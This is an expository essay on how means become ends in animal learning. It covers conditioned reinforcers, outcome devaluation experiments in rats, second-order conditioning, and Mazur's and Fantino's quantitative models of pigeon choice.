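# Conditioned reinforcers, acquired drives and functional autonomy of motives

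## The question of means that become ends, and the tests for it

People and other animals often come to work for things that were at first useful only for getting something else. Psychologists have described versions of this observation as conditioned reinforcement, acquired drive and functional autonomy. A rat presses a lever for a light that used to come on before food. An adult works for money and then can't bring himself to spend it. Psychologists studied such cases in the laboratory in the first half of the twentieth century, and neuroscientists and computer scientists have since added their own accounts. The accounts differ on what has changed in the animal, and on whether it now values the useful thing for itself or only behaves as if it did.

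John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the problem in *Utilitarianism* (1863), before the experiments were done. He remarked that money initially has no more appeal than a pile of shiny pebbles, since all its worth lies in what it will buy. Yet "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it", and that desire can keep growing while the desires that money once served are fading. Mill explained this by association, arguing that money has accompanied so many satisfactions that people come to want it directly. He thought the same of power and fame, although each seems to bring some pleasure of its own from the start.

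If a man wants money only for wine and travel, he should care less about money as he loses interest in them. If he cares more, something else must be sustaining his desire for money. This isn't conclusive, because an old man may hoard against illness, and then money is still a means to security. (The psychologist Gordon Allport later made the miser one of his own examples.) But the form of the argument is sound, and experimenters still use it when they take away the value of the end and see what happens to the pursuit of the means.

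Later in the same chapter, Mill described a different process. He wrote that the will starts as an offshoot of desire but can then come under the control of habit, so that people keep doing things they no longer desire. A man might save for thirty years in this way without any love of money, though from the outside he would look much like the miser.

In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that Mill's treatment of money was confused. Mill held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, and he reconciled this with the miser's desire for money by calling money a "part" of the miser's happiness. Moore replied that coins are not part of anybody's feelings, and that Mill had erased the distinction between means and ends on which his own theory depended. He also accused Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable. These objections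 do not refute Mill's observation about misers, but they do separate the factual question of whether someone wants money as an end from the ethical question of whether money is worth wanting. The experiments bear only on the factual question.

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) distinguishes means from ends by describing a decision-maker with two stores of knowledge. One holds beliefs about what leads to what, such as that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The other is a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it is in itself, such as ten for the chocolate and zero for the open fridge. An end is anything with a number other than zero, so the fridge is worth opening only as a means. On this account, a means has become an end when its own number has moved away from zero, and a thing can be both at once, wanted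 partly for itself and partly for what it brings.

### The rat, the light and the lever

One example illustrates almost all the experimental vocabulary. An experimenter keeps a rat short of food, which is called deprivation. The theorist infers that this makes the rat hungry. The hunger is a drive, which Oxford University Press' *Glossary* of learning theory defines as motivation arising from a biological need.

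A light comes on for ten seconds, and then two food pellets drop into a hungry rat's cup. At first the light has no effect on the rat. After a few dozen pairings, the rat goes to the cup when the light comes on, before the food arrives. This is classical conditioning, in which the rat learns that one event goes with another and its behaviour doesn't affect whether the food arrives. In instrumental conditioning, a pellet comes only if the rat presses a lever, so it presses more. The pellet is a reinforcer, a consequence that strengthens the behaviour that produced it. It is a primary reinforcer because food has this effect on a hungry rat without earlier training. If the experimenter stops the food, the rat gradually stops pressing the lever, or stops going to the cup when the light comes on. Psychologists use the word "extinction" for both this decline and the procedure of withholding the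 food.

Suppose a rat keeps pressing a lever that turns on a light and does nothing else. The rat may want the light itself. It may want food and expect the light to bring some, in which case the light is still a means. Or, if it used to press this lever for pellets, it may be repeating an old response with no particular interest in what follows. These explanations can also be true in combination. Watching the rat press can't show which of them apply, and the same ambiguity appears in research on tokens, money and fear. Experimenters try to resolve it in four main ways.

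### Teaching a new response

The simplest precaution is to keep the lever out of the cage while the rat learns that the light comes before food. The experimenter then adds the lever, which turns on the light but never produces food. If pressing increases, food cannot have reinforced it directly, because food has never followed a press. Rats may press just to make something happen, so the test needs a control. This is usually a second lever that turns on a different stimulus, which the rat knows equally well but which never came before food.

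Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, ran a version of this test with sounds instead of lights. Over four days, 22 hungry rats heard one sound 48 times, each time followed by two sucrose pellets, and another sound 48 times with nothing after it. The experimenters then removed the food cup and added two levers, each playing one of the sounds for two seconds when pressed. The rats pressed more for the sound that had come before sucrose.

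The same rats had also learned about a third sound. Before any food training, the experimenters had played it twelve times just before the sound that would later signal sucrose. When the rats heard the third sound after food training, they went to the food cup more than they did for a control sound, as though they expected pellets, but they would not press a lever to hear it. So a stimulus can make a rat expect food without reinforcing anything the rat does. The experimenters always ran the lever test for this sound before the test for the sucrose sound, but a second experiment, with 15 rats, makes it unlikely that test order explains the result. It kept the same order but paired the two sounds after the food training, when the sucrose sound already had some value that could transfer, and this time the rats did press for the sound that had preceded it.

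The result weakens the idea that rats work for a signal merely because it brings food to mind, but it doesn't establish that they want the sucrose sound for itself. Their learning a new response to get a signal rules out only the explanation that they are repeating old lever habits. A rat that sees the light as a step toward food would also have good reason to learn a new way of turning it on.

### Persistence in extinction

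Persistence alone doesn't show that a means has become an end. A rat that goes on pressing for the light long after food has stopped following it may not yet have found out that the food has stopped. How soon it finds out depends on how it was trained. For a rat that got a pellet after every press, the change is obvious when the pellets stop. A rat that got one after every tenth press, on average, is used to long runs without food, so it keeps going for longer. This difference, which the Oxford University Press glossary lists as the partial reinforcement extinction effect, doesn't require the second rat to care more about pressing or the light.

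An animal that stops pressing may still value the light, since extinguished responses return after time passes or when the experimenter moves the animal to a different cage. Each unrewarded press also presents the light without food, which weakens the value the test is supposed to measure. Persistence is useful for comparing two stimuli after matched training, but it is weak evidence about whether a means has become an end.

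### Outcome devaluation

The third method turns Mill's argument into a procedure. The rat learns to press a lever for pellets. Then, with the lever removed, the experimenter makes the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by following a meal of them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. The experimenter then returns the lever and counts presses. The rat should press less if it presses to get pellets, but carry on if it presses because the lever is there.

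Experimenters give this test in extinction, without delivering any pellets, which can seem perverse when the whole question is about pellets. The reasoning goes like this:

1. During training the rat learned that pressing brings a pellet, and at that time pellets were good.
2. Later, away from the lever, it learned that pellets are now bad. It has never pressed the lever and received a bad pellet.
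3. If the test delivered pellets, a press would now have a nasty consequence, and that alone would discourage pressing. Even a rat with no idea of what the lever produces would slow down after a few of them.
4. With no pellets, the rat can get from "pellets are bad" to "don't press" only by combining the two things it already knows. A drop in pressing from the very start of the test is therefore evidence that it has combined them.
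5. Pressing will fall anyway because food has stopped. So the experimenter needs a comparison, in the form of other rats whose food is still good or a second lever that used to produce a different food, tested under the same conditions.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) shows how much step 3 matters. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half were given an injection that made them sick straight after a session with the sugar water. The others had the injection six hours later, too late to associate the sickness with the drink. In extinction the next day, the rats that had been sick at once did less of the action nearest the reward than the others did, but just as much of the earlier one. When the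 rats could later earn sugar water again, both actions fell, so a test with the drink present would have missed the difference between them.

When a rat doesn't slow down, the result is harder to interpret, because the devaluation may have failed, so experimenters need to check that it worked. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats ate one of two foods for an hour, then had a ten-minute test with both actions available and unrewarded. Afterwards they were offered both foods freely, to see whether they had gone off the one they had just eaten. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports a different check. Rats given amphetamine kept pressing for a food that had made them ill, but they had clearly learned to dislike it, because in the same session they cut their visits to the food cup to about 39% of the earlier level, and they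 also pressed less when the food came back in a later test. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that many devaluations are incomplete, partly because a rat can refuse the food before its aversion is complete. They add that some of the remaining pressing may be the rat testing whether the lever still yields nothing.

A subtler problem is that the rat may not know its tastes have changed. Rigoli describes a study in which hungry rats learned to press for food, and half of them then ate until they were full. In extinction, the full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones. They had only ever eaten this food when hungry, so they had not learned that it is worth little to them when full. Once presses produced food again, the full rats stopped within a few trials. The same can happen with illness. In a second experiment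 by Balleine and colleagues, rats cut back on the earlier of the two actions only if they had tasted the sugar water again after being sick. A rat that keeps pressing at the same rate may therefore be working for a goal but mistaken about what the goal is worth.

If the checks all come out well and the rat still presses a lever that used to give food, the usual conclusion is that pressing has become a habit, as saving has for Mill's man who saves without loving money. This does not show that the rat has come to value pressing. To test whether the light has a value of its own, the experimenter has to combine devaluation with a new response by pairing the light with food, devaluing the food, and only then introducing a lever that turns on the light. The rat has no old habit of pressing this lever, and it no longer wants the food that the light might signal. Pressing under these conditions is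 the best single piece of evidence that the light itself has value, and Rigoli chiefly relies on it.

### Paying for the stimulus

The last method tests whether a rat will give up food to see the light. One lever might deliver food, and another less food together with the light. If the light is only a means to food, a rat that understands the arrangement has no reason to choose the second lever. The method also lets an experimenter measure how much the rat values the light in terms of food, as well as whether it values the light at all.

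Giving up reward shows that an animal values the means above the end only if the animal has learned what it is losing and could easily do otherwise. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a sweet drink and then reversed the rule. The drink now came free every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the clock, so pressing could only lose the mouse its reward. During this hour-long test, mice with a week of practice on the final training schedule pressed more than mice with two days of it, and got less to drink. Judged only by the reward they lost, the well-practised mice valued pressing above the drink. Manusky and colleagues call the behaviour habit, with good reason, since the same mice had also ignored devaluation. Similarly, pigeons may go on pecking a lighted key that signals grain even when each peck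 cancels the grain. A choice between two newly learned responses is therefore a better test than a well-practised response.

### What is supposed to have changed

Six rival concepts describe these cases, and each locates the change in a different place. A conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus that has changed in its effect, so that a once-neutral light now strengthens whatever behaviour turns it on. An acquired drive is a new way of arousing a state, as when a cage in which a rat has had shocks comes to frighten it and the fear drives it to escape. Functional autonomy is Allport's claim that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then no longer depend on it. In habit, the change is in a response, which the situation now triggers regardless of what the outcome is currently worth. Incentive salience is a cue's attraction, which makes the rat "want" the light and draws the rat to it, whether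 or not the rat likes it. In machine learning, a value function gives the total future reward that a learner expects from a given state, and this value can rise for "light on" while the reward for the light itself stays at zero.

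## Conditioned reinforcers and whether they are valued for themselves

A conditioned reinforcer is a once-neutral stimulus that an animal will work for because of its past relation to another reinforcer. This excludes some similar cases. If rats will press for a light before any training, the light is a reinforcer but not a conditioned one. If a light sends a rat to the food cup but the rat won't press to turn it on, the light is only a signal. And if rats press for the light just because they have seen it many times, it isn't a conditioned reinforcer, because its relation to food isn't why they press. The definition doesn't settle whether the animal wants the stimulus for itself. Some theorists think such stimuli only guide animals towards food, as signposts do, and don't reinforce anything.

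Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who discovered classical conditioning, came close to demonstrating conditioned reinforcement with dogs. A dog in his laboratory first learned that the ticking of a metronome came before food. The experimenters then repeatedly showed it a black square before the ticking, without any food, and the dog came to salivate at the square. But it never had to do anything to see the square. In the 1930s, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner made the animal act to produce the stimulus. His rats had learned to expect food when they heard the feeder operate, and they then pressed a lever that produced only the sound.

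Skinner called this conditioned reinforcement, while the learning theorist Clark Hull called it secondary reinforcement. Hull held that animals learn only if a reinforcer follows the response, as the textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* explains. But rats learn even the early turns of a long maze, where the food is still far off. Hull could account for this if the sights and smells along the way had become reinforcers themselves.

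### The click of the feeder

In 1938 the psychologist B. R. Bugelski trained rats to press a lever for food, and the feeder clicked each time it delivered a pellet. He then stopped the food, but for some of the rats each press still produced the click. Those rats pressed more before they gave up than the rats whose presses produced nothing. This suggests that the click had become a reinforcer and partly made up for the missing food.

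Generalization decrement, the tendency of animals to respond less when the situation differs from the one in which they learned the response, could also explain the difference. The group that still heard the click had lost only the food, but the silent group had lost both, so its situation had changed more. Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010), in *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, repeat this objection from the learning theorist Nicholas Mackintosh. Suppose a fan had hummed all through training and the experimenter switched it off in extinction for half the rats. Those rats might well press less, but that wouldn't show that the others were pressing to hear the fan.

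The new-response test avoids the problem, and Gerdjikov and colleagues ran a version of it with darkness. Their rats first learned to press a lever for food in one box. Then, in another box with the levers withdrawn, the lights went off for three seconds at a time, 80 times a day for four days. A pellet followed every time on the first day, but only about a third of the time on the other days, because earlier research had found that partial pairing makes a stronger conditioned reinforcer. For the test, the experimenters extended two levers into the box, one that turned off the lights for three seconds and one that did nothing. Rats given no drug (the study was mainly about amphetamine) pressed the lever that turned off the lights more. Generalization decrement can't explain this, since darkness had never followed a press in training and, if anything, made the test less like what the rats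 had learned.

As the glossary in the review *The amygdala* describes this procedure, the usual control is a lever that does nothing. This control can't rule out that rats, which are nocturnal, simply like the dark, so Gerdjikov and colleagues added two more groups of 12 rats. One group experienced the darkness without food, and the other got the food without the darkness. Neither group pressed the darkness lever significantly more than the inactive one, and the darkness-only group tended to press it less. So darkness became reinforcing because it was paired with food.

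### Working for a cue after its food has gone bad

The rats may still have pressed because they hoped for pellets. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, combined the new-response test with devaluation. Their rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water, and then received the sugar water with lithium chloride. They later still pressed a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

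Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) knew of only that one earlier test. In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, they report a similar one with 11 hungry rats. A 30-second cue came with three flavoured sugar pellets, while for most of the rats a control cue came with nothing. After two to three weeks of this, about half the rats ate the pellets in their home cages and were injected with lithium chloride straight afterwards. The others had the pellets and the injections on different days. The experimenters repeated this until the first group refused the pellets, which took two or three rounds. They then removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. On average, every second response on one turned on the food cue for a second, and every second response on the other turned on the control cue. Over three half-hour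 sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue (p = 0.043), and whether they had come to dislike its pellets made no detectable difference (p > 0.62).

With five or six rats in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop. (The published analysis also has 26 degrees of freedom, more than 11 rats can supply unless it counted each rat more than once.) A second experiment by Burke and colleagues, with 24 rats, adds some support. The twelve rats that had only sham surgery again preferred the food cue, whether or not they had come to dislike the pellets. The other twelve had damage to the basolateral amygdala, a brain region that animals need for much of their learning about rewards. They learned as well as the others to expect food when the cue came on, but they did not work for the cue.

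Gerdjikov and colleagues also tested devaluation, in 27 rats. After two injections the rats ate far fewer pellets, but they did not press significantly less (p = 0.11). With so few rats, some of them on amphetamine, a real decline could still produce a p-value that high. In these experiments, a cue kept much of its power after its food was devalued, but the experiments are too small to show that it kept all of it.

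### General value and the value of a particular food

Burke and colleagues suspected that an ordinary cue both puts the rat in a good state, regardless of which food it predicts, and brings a particular food to mind. Only the second effect should depend on how much the rat values that food now. To separate the two effects, they trained five rats with transreinforcer blocking, a method that relies on animals learning little about a new signal when an old one already predicts everything that happens.

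Suppose the two foods are banana and chocolate pellets. The rats like them equally but can tell them apart, since a rat that has eaten its fill of one prefers the other. One light comes before banana pellets and another before chocolate. Next, a sound accompanies the banana light, and banana pellets follow as usual. The rats learn almost nothing about this sound because they already expected those pellets. A different sound accompanies the chocolate light, but banana pellets follow instead of chocolate. This sound gains little general value because the rats expected something they like just as much. But they didn't expect the banana flavour, so the sound becomes a signal for banana in particular.

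The rats worked more for the banana sound than for the redundant one (p = 0.006), and about as hard as for a light that had come before food in the ordinary way. In a companion study, Burke and colleagues found that devaluing the food eliminated responding for a cue of this kind. In the doctoral dissertation *The associative basis of conditioned reinforcement*, Burke (2009) adds that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also impaired responding for such a cue, but not for cues with general value.

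So a rat can work for a cue purely as a means, even when the cue passes the new-response test. This is a problem for the common shortcut of using pressing for a cue to measure the cue's own value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, for instance, uses this measure on the ground that devaluing the reward doesn't normally affect pressing for the cue. But devaluation did affect pressing for the banana sound.

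It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that Sharpe and colleagues' rats wouldn't press to hear a sound that made them expect pellets. It may matter that pellets had directly followed the banana sound but never the sound in the earlier experiment. But the banana experiment used only five rats, so the discrepancy may not justify much theorizing.

### One step further from the food

Pavlov's black square is an example of second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a new cue through an old one, without the original reward. Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla used it in 1975 to test whether responding to each cue depends on the food's value. In such an experiment, for example, a light first comes before food. A tone then comes before the light, without food. Finally, the experimenter devalues the food. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* reports that Holland and Rescorla's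 rats then responded less to the first-order cue (the light in this example) but not to the second-order cue (the tone). Rigoli cites work that Rescorla published in 1980 for the same pattern.

This seems backwards, because the tone is connected with food only through the light. A likely explanation is that the rats linked each signal to what came with it during learning. The light came with food, so they linked it to the food. The tone came with the light and whatever excitement the light aroused. If the rats linked the tone directly to that excitement, a later change in the food would not affect that link. Rigoli describes a similar result with fear, from a study by Rizley and Rescorla. Rats learned that one cue came before a shock and that a second cue came before the first. The experimenters then presented the first cue without shocks until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats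 still reacted to the second.

If this holds more widely, the things furthest from the original reward should best keep their effect when the reward loses its value. However, these experiments used a chain of only two steps, and they measured how rats react to a tone, not whether they will work to hear it. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet devalued the food and then tested a second-order cue as a conditioned reinforcer. The rats may also have reacted to the tone automatically. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* treats the reduced responding to the first-order cue as evidence that rats think of the food and do not simply connect the cue with a response. By the same logic, a rat that had simply connected the tone with a response would keep responding to it after the food lost its value, and could do so without valuing the tone.

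Rats respond less to the light after the food is devalued, yet Parkinson and colleagues' rats still pressed to turn on a cue for devalued food. Rigoli proposes that such a cue is partly a means and partly an end. On this view, a rat that wants the food less has less reason to look for it when the light appears, but still has some reason to turn on the light.

### Rigoli's case for new ends

Rigoli concludes that conditioned reinforcement adds new ends to those animals are born with. During classical conditioning the cue acquires a cached value, a stored number that the animal updates by trial and error and can use without working out what will follow. When the animal later decides what to do, this number enters its reward function, so turning on the cue counts as good in itself. Rats still seek the cue when the food paired with it has gone bad, which Rigoli takes as evidence that the value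 is cached. They will also perform an action to get the cue, which Rigoli takes as evidence that the value has entered the reward function.

A critic might object that cached values cannot, by definition, belong to the reward function, because they are estimates of reward and the reward function determines what reward is. Rigoli replies that anyone who thinks an animal can learn its reward function has to let learned values into it. This answers the objection about definitions but leaves open the factual question of whether the rat values the cue for itself. A cue with a cached value might strengthen lever pressing each time it follows a press, even if the rat never treats the cue as a goal. An experimenter could test for this by letting the rat learn to press for the cue and then devaluing the cue instead of the food. Burke and colleagues didn't do this, so their results fit either account.

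Rigoli also suggests why such a mechanism might have evolved. Nobody can think through every line of play in chess, and hunting was probably no simpler for early humans. An animal that just seeks whatever has usually led to food saves a great deal of planning. This makes acquired ends more plausible, though a rat would save much the same effort if it treated the cue as a means and rarely checked whether it still led to food.

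The idea also applies to unpleasant outcomes. Rats avoid pressing a lever that turns on a cue for shock, and in a gambling task people avoided options whose payouts appeared together with such a cue. Pigeons preferred a food cue on its own to the same cue accompanied by a stimulus that had signalled that no food was coming. Animals also choose options that produce a safety signal, a cue that has meant no shock is coming. Rigoli acknowledges that researchers have not yet shown that animals want the safety signal for itself rather than for the safety.

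The conclusion is broad, but very few experiments have devalued the reward, and Rigoli concedes that none has varied the amount of training. Rats that press a lever for food tend to ignore devaluation only after long practice, so cues too might acquire independent value only after many pairings. The existing results are weak evidence against this, since Gerdjikov and colleagues trained their rats on the cue for four days and Burke and colleagues for two to three weeks, and neither found a significant effect of devaluation. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) gives another reason to doubt the parallel. After long training, mice kept pressing a lever even when the reward was devalued, but they still licked and checked less for it, just as briefly trained mice did. Long training had changed lever pressing but not the responses that depend on classical conditioning,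 the process that also gives conditioned reinforcers their value.

A one-second light is also very different from the things that people pursue as ends. Rigoli imagines someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents, and who has come to value each of these. The person may then infer that all three show respect for tradition, and start to pursue it in situations where nobody ever rewarded it. Rigoli calls this speculative, and researchers have yet to test it.

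People may also come to value things as ends by watching others pursue them, without any pairing with reward. Rigoli's best evidence is a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. Receiving a plastic disc for a correct response did not improve the children's performance at first, but it did after they had watched other children receive discs. Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself, because the children had never seen it lead to anything else they wanted. But a child who sees an adult handing out discs may well suppose that they are useful for something, and would then want them as a means.

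## How strong conditioned reinforcers are and how fast they fade

How hard an animal will work for a conditioned reinforcer depends mostly on how soon food follows it. Psychologists learned the details largely from pigeons pecking at lighted keys, because a key can change colour each time the bird completes a step towards getting grain.

### Chains of signals

In a chain schedule, the animal must complete several stages, called links, in order. Each link has its own signal, and food comes only at the end of the last one. A pigeon might peck a blue key until it turns green, then peck the green key until it turns red, then peck the red key for grain. If each new colour is a conditioned reinforcer, it should reward the pecking that produced it, and these rewards should keep the pigeon responding through a long chain, as Hull thought they kept an animal moving through a maze.

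Lewis Gollub tested this in a 1958 Harvard dissertation, using chains of five links, each with its own colour. In each link, the first peck after a minute had passed moved the pigeon on to the next, and in the fifth it brought food. Gollub compared this with a tandem schedule, which has the same requirements but keeps one colour throughout. The pigeons pecked less on the chain than on the tandem schedule, even though the colours showed how far they had come. They typically began to give up completely in the first link, although they could have had food every five minutes. The psychologist Edmund Fantino later found much the same with rats. He even tried a cage so small that pressing the lever seemed the only convenient thing to do, but the rats turned their backs on the lever.

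The likely reason is that the first colour is never on when food is near. A pigeon that can tell the colours apart learns that the first one means a long wait, so it has little reason to peck. On the tandem schedule, the single colour is also on right before food. When Duncan and Fantino (1972) gave pigeons a choice, the birds strongly preferred an unbroken wait to an equally long chain divided into two signalled halves.

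Rats may keep reacting to a second-order cue after the food has been devalued, which fits the idea that the things furthest from the original reward are the most likely to become ends in themselves. In a long chain, however, the distant signals have very little power to begin with.

### Mazur's hyperbolic rule

James Mazur's rule gives the strength of a cue as a number. Mazur (1997), in *Choice, delay, probability, and conditioned reinforcement*, relates it to the time that an animal spends in the presence of the cue before food arrives:

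V = Σ Pᵢ / (1 + K·Dᵢ)

V is the value of the cue. Each Dᵢ is a possible delay before the food, in seconds, and Pᵢ is the probability of that delay. K measures how steeply value falls with waiting, and Σ means the terms for all possible delays are added. If food is certain and K is 0.2, a delay of 5 seconds gives a value of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. A delay of 10 seconds gives 0.33, and one of 20 seconds gives 0.20. The cue therefore loses half its value over the first 5 seconds of delay, but only another 0.13 between 10 and 20 seconds.

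Because the curve is steep at the start, a cue with a variable delay to food can have more value than one with a fixed delay of the same average length. A cue that precedes food by 2 seconds half the time and by 18 seconds the other half has a value of about 0.47, compared with 0.33 for a cue that always precedes it by 10 seconds. Consistent with this, pigeons prefer variable delays to fixed ones.

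Mazur came to think that the rule is about the cue, not just the delay to food, because of trials that end without food. Suppose a pigeon picks an option that gives food half the time, after 10 seconds. If a light comes on every time the pigeon picks this option, it may spend 20 or 30 seconds with the light, over two or three trials, before getting any food. The rule then gives the light a value of about 0.25. If the light comes on only when food is on the way, its value is 0.33, even though the pigeon gets no more food.

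Pigeons chose the uncertain option much more often when the light was omitted from the trials without food. Mazur (1995), in *Conditioned reinforcement and choice with delayed and uncertain primary reinforcers*, reports a case in which their preference for an option increased after food was removed from half of its trials. This is hard to explain if the pigeons were choosing based on food alone. But *Species differences between rats and pigeons in choices* reports that rats in a similar experiment showed no such effect, so this evidence may apply only to pigeons.

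### Fantino's delay-reduction theory

Mazur's basic rule applies to each cue separately. Fantino thought that a cue's strength also depends on how long the animal usually waits for food. Similarly, after an hour at a bus stop, most people would be glad to see either of two buses, even if one is somewhat slower.

The usual test is a procedure called concurrent chains. A pigeon chooses between two keys, each on a variable-interval schedule, under which a peck works only after an unpredictable time that averages, for example, two minutes. A successful peck turns off the other key and starts the pecked key's terminal link, a new colour in which the pigeon can earn food. The experimenter measures preference by how the pigeon divides its pecks between the keys in the choice phase, or initial links. Romanowich (2007), in *The effects of temporal context on preference in a multiple schedule*, explains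 why pecking for the food itself would be a poor measure. Pecking faster brings food sooner if food comes after every 25 pecks, but hardly helps on a variable-interval schedule. A pigeon might therefore peck faster for one food source without liking it more.

Early experiments suggested that animals follow the matching law, dividing their responses in proportion to the rewards. If one terminal link gives food after 30 seconds on average and the other after 90, the first gives food three times as fast and should get 75% of the pecks. Fantino then tried unequal initial links. One key had an average wait of 30 seconds before a 90-second terminal link, and the other had 90 seconds before a 30-second terminal link, so the total wait was 120 seconds on both. The pigeons came to make about 90% of their pecks on the key with the 30-second terminal link, more than the 75% that the matching law predicted.

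Fantino (1969), in *Choice and rate of reinforcement*, proposed that what matters is how much each signal reduces the expected wait:

preference for left = (T − t_L) / [(T − t_L) + (T − t_R)]

T is the average time to food from the start of the choice phase, and t_L and t_R are the average times to food once the left or right terminal link has begun. Suppose the terminal links take 30 and 90 seconds and both initial links average 120. With two such schedules running side by side, the pigeon gets into one terminal link or the other after about 60 seconds. It then waits another 60 on average, so T is 120. The 30-second signal cuts the wait by 90 seconds and the 90-second signal by 30, and 90 out of 120 is 75%. The result changes if the choice phase is shorter or longer:

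| Average of both initial links | T | Reduction, 30-second link | Reduction, 90-second link | Predicted preference for shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 80 s | 50 s | −10 s | 100% |
| 120 s | 120 s | 90 s | 30 s | 75% |
| 600 s | 360 s | 330 s | 270 s | 55% |

In the top row, the 90-second signal means that the pigeon must wait longer than average. The theory therefore predicts that the signal will not act as a reinforcer and that the pigeon will peck only the other key.

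Fantino's pigeons behaved much as the table predicts. They chose the shorter terminal link almost exclusively with short initial links, about as often as the matching law predicts with medium ones, and not much more than half the time with long ones. The formula also gives 90% for the unequal schedules, but Fantino had devised it with that result in mind.

A better test of the theory uses a cue that is followed by food but signals a longer wait than average. In 1974 R. Auge alternated two schedules, one giving food after a minute and the other after five. Pigeons could make an observing response, a peck that showed them a colour indicating which schedule was running but did not affect the food. Only the colour for the one-minute schedule kept them pecking, although food followed both colours, so pairing with food was not enough to make a colour reinforcing. Fantino's theory predicts this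 result because the average wait was three minutes, and only the one-minute colour signalled a shorter one.

### Where the theory fails

Mazur (2004), in *Varying initial-link and terminal-link durations in concurrent-chains schedules*, found two results that don't fit Fantino's formula. When one delay is always three times the other, the formula predicts that preference for the shorter delay rises in a straight line as both delays grow. (It reduces to 0.5 + t/2I, where t is the shorter delay and I is the average time to enter a terminal link.) Mazur found a curve instead. In a second experiment, the delays stayed at 2 and 12 seconds while the initial links grew longer. The formula predicts that the pigeons will end up indifferent, but their preference for the shorter delay levelled off above 50%.

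Mazur's own theory of these choices, the hyperbolic value-added model, accounts for both results. It subtracts the value of the signals in the choice phase from the hyperbolic value of each terminal signal. When the choice phase is very long, its signals are worth almost nothing, so preference depends only on the two terminal signals. With K at 0.2, these are worth 0.71 and 0.29. In the simplest version of the model, preference then stays at about 71%, however much longer the choice phase gets.

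The models differ less than these experiments suggest. A third, Randolph Grace's contextual-choice model, starts from the matching law and gives the terminal delays more weight when they are long compared with the initial links. According to Romanowich, it explained over 90% of the variation in 19 published studies, while an updated version of Fantino's theory explained 54%, but Grace's model had more adjustable numbers. Romanowich reports that when Mazur (2001), in *Hyperbolic value addition and general models of animal choice*, allowed some adjustment in all three models, they accounted for 91% (Grace), 89% (Mazur) and 83% (Fantino). Mazur (2000), in *Two- versus three-alternative concurrent-chain schedules*, also found that adding a third option with a 30-second delay weakened pigeons' preference between the other two, which the other models predict but Grace's doesn't.

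A more basic question is whether animals want more conditioned reinforcers, as they want more food. In 1969 Richard Schuster gave pigeons a choice between two terminal links with identical food schedules, one of which also produced a brief food-paired stimulus after every 11 pecks. The pigeons pecked faster in that link, as if the stimuli were reinforcing, but all five preferred the other link, perhaps because they disliked the extra pecking the stimuli induced. In 1972 Nancy Squires removed that problem by delivering the stimuli on a time schedule. The aversion disappeared, but the pigeons showed no consistent preference for the link with the extra stimuli.

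Fantino's theory easily explains this, because the extra stimuli don't bring food any closer. The results of *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate* (Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez, 2006) are harder to explain with it. Pigeons had two observing keys that produced the same food signal at different rates. Food didn't depend on which key they pecked, but they divided their pecks in proportion to how often each key produced the signal. Fantino and three colleagues then moved the observing keys into the terminal links of concurrent chains, and their four pigeons did not prefer the link with more frequent signals. So pigeons will peck more at whichever key produces a food signal more often, but they don't seem to seek out situations that offer more such signals.

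### When the food stops

In all these experiments food kept coming. When it stops, animals gradually stop working for the cue, as Rigoli notes, but how fast they stop varies a good deal. Burke and colleagues' rats still preferred their food cue during three half-hour sessions without pellets. In 1965, Fantino stopped the food for four pigeons on concurrent chains. They soon gave up pecking in the terminal links, but over four sessions they kept pecking hard in the choice phase, where pecking could produce only the terminal colours. When a pigeon was sitting idle in a terminal link and Fantino restarted the choice phase by hand, the bird immediately went back to pecking fast.

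The pigeons seem to have worked for a signal after they stopped treating it as a sign that pecking would bring food. But they had learned to peck the choice keys while food was still available, so without a test of whether the signal could reinforce a new response, habit could also explain their pecking.

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of classical conditioning, each presentation of a cue moves its value a fixed fraction of the way towards the value of the reward that follows. When no reward follows, the cue loses that fraction of its remaining value. If the fraction is a tenth, 35% of the value is left after ten unrewarded presentations and 4% after thirty.

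The partial pairing that Gerdjikov and colleagues used makes a stronger conditioned reinforcer than consistent pairing does, probably for the same reason that partial reinforcement makes lever pressing last longer in extinction. Under the rule, a cue that came before food only a third of the time should instead have about a third of the value of one that always did, and should lose it at the same proportional rate.

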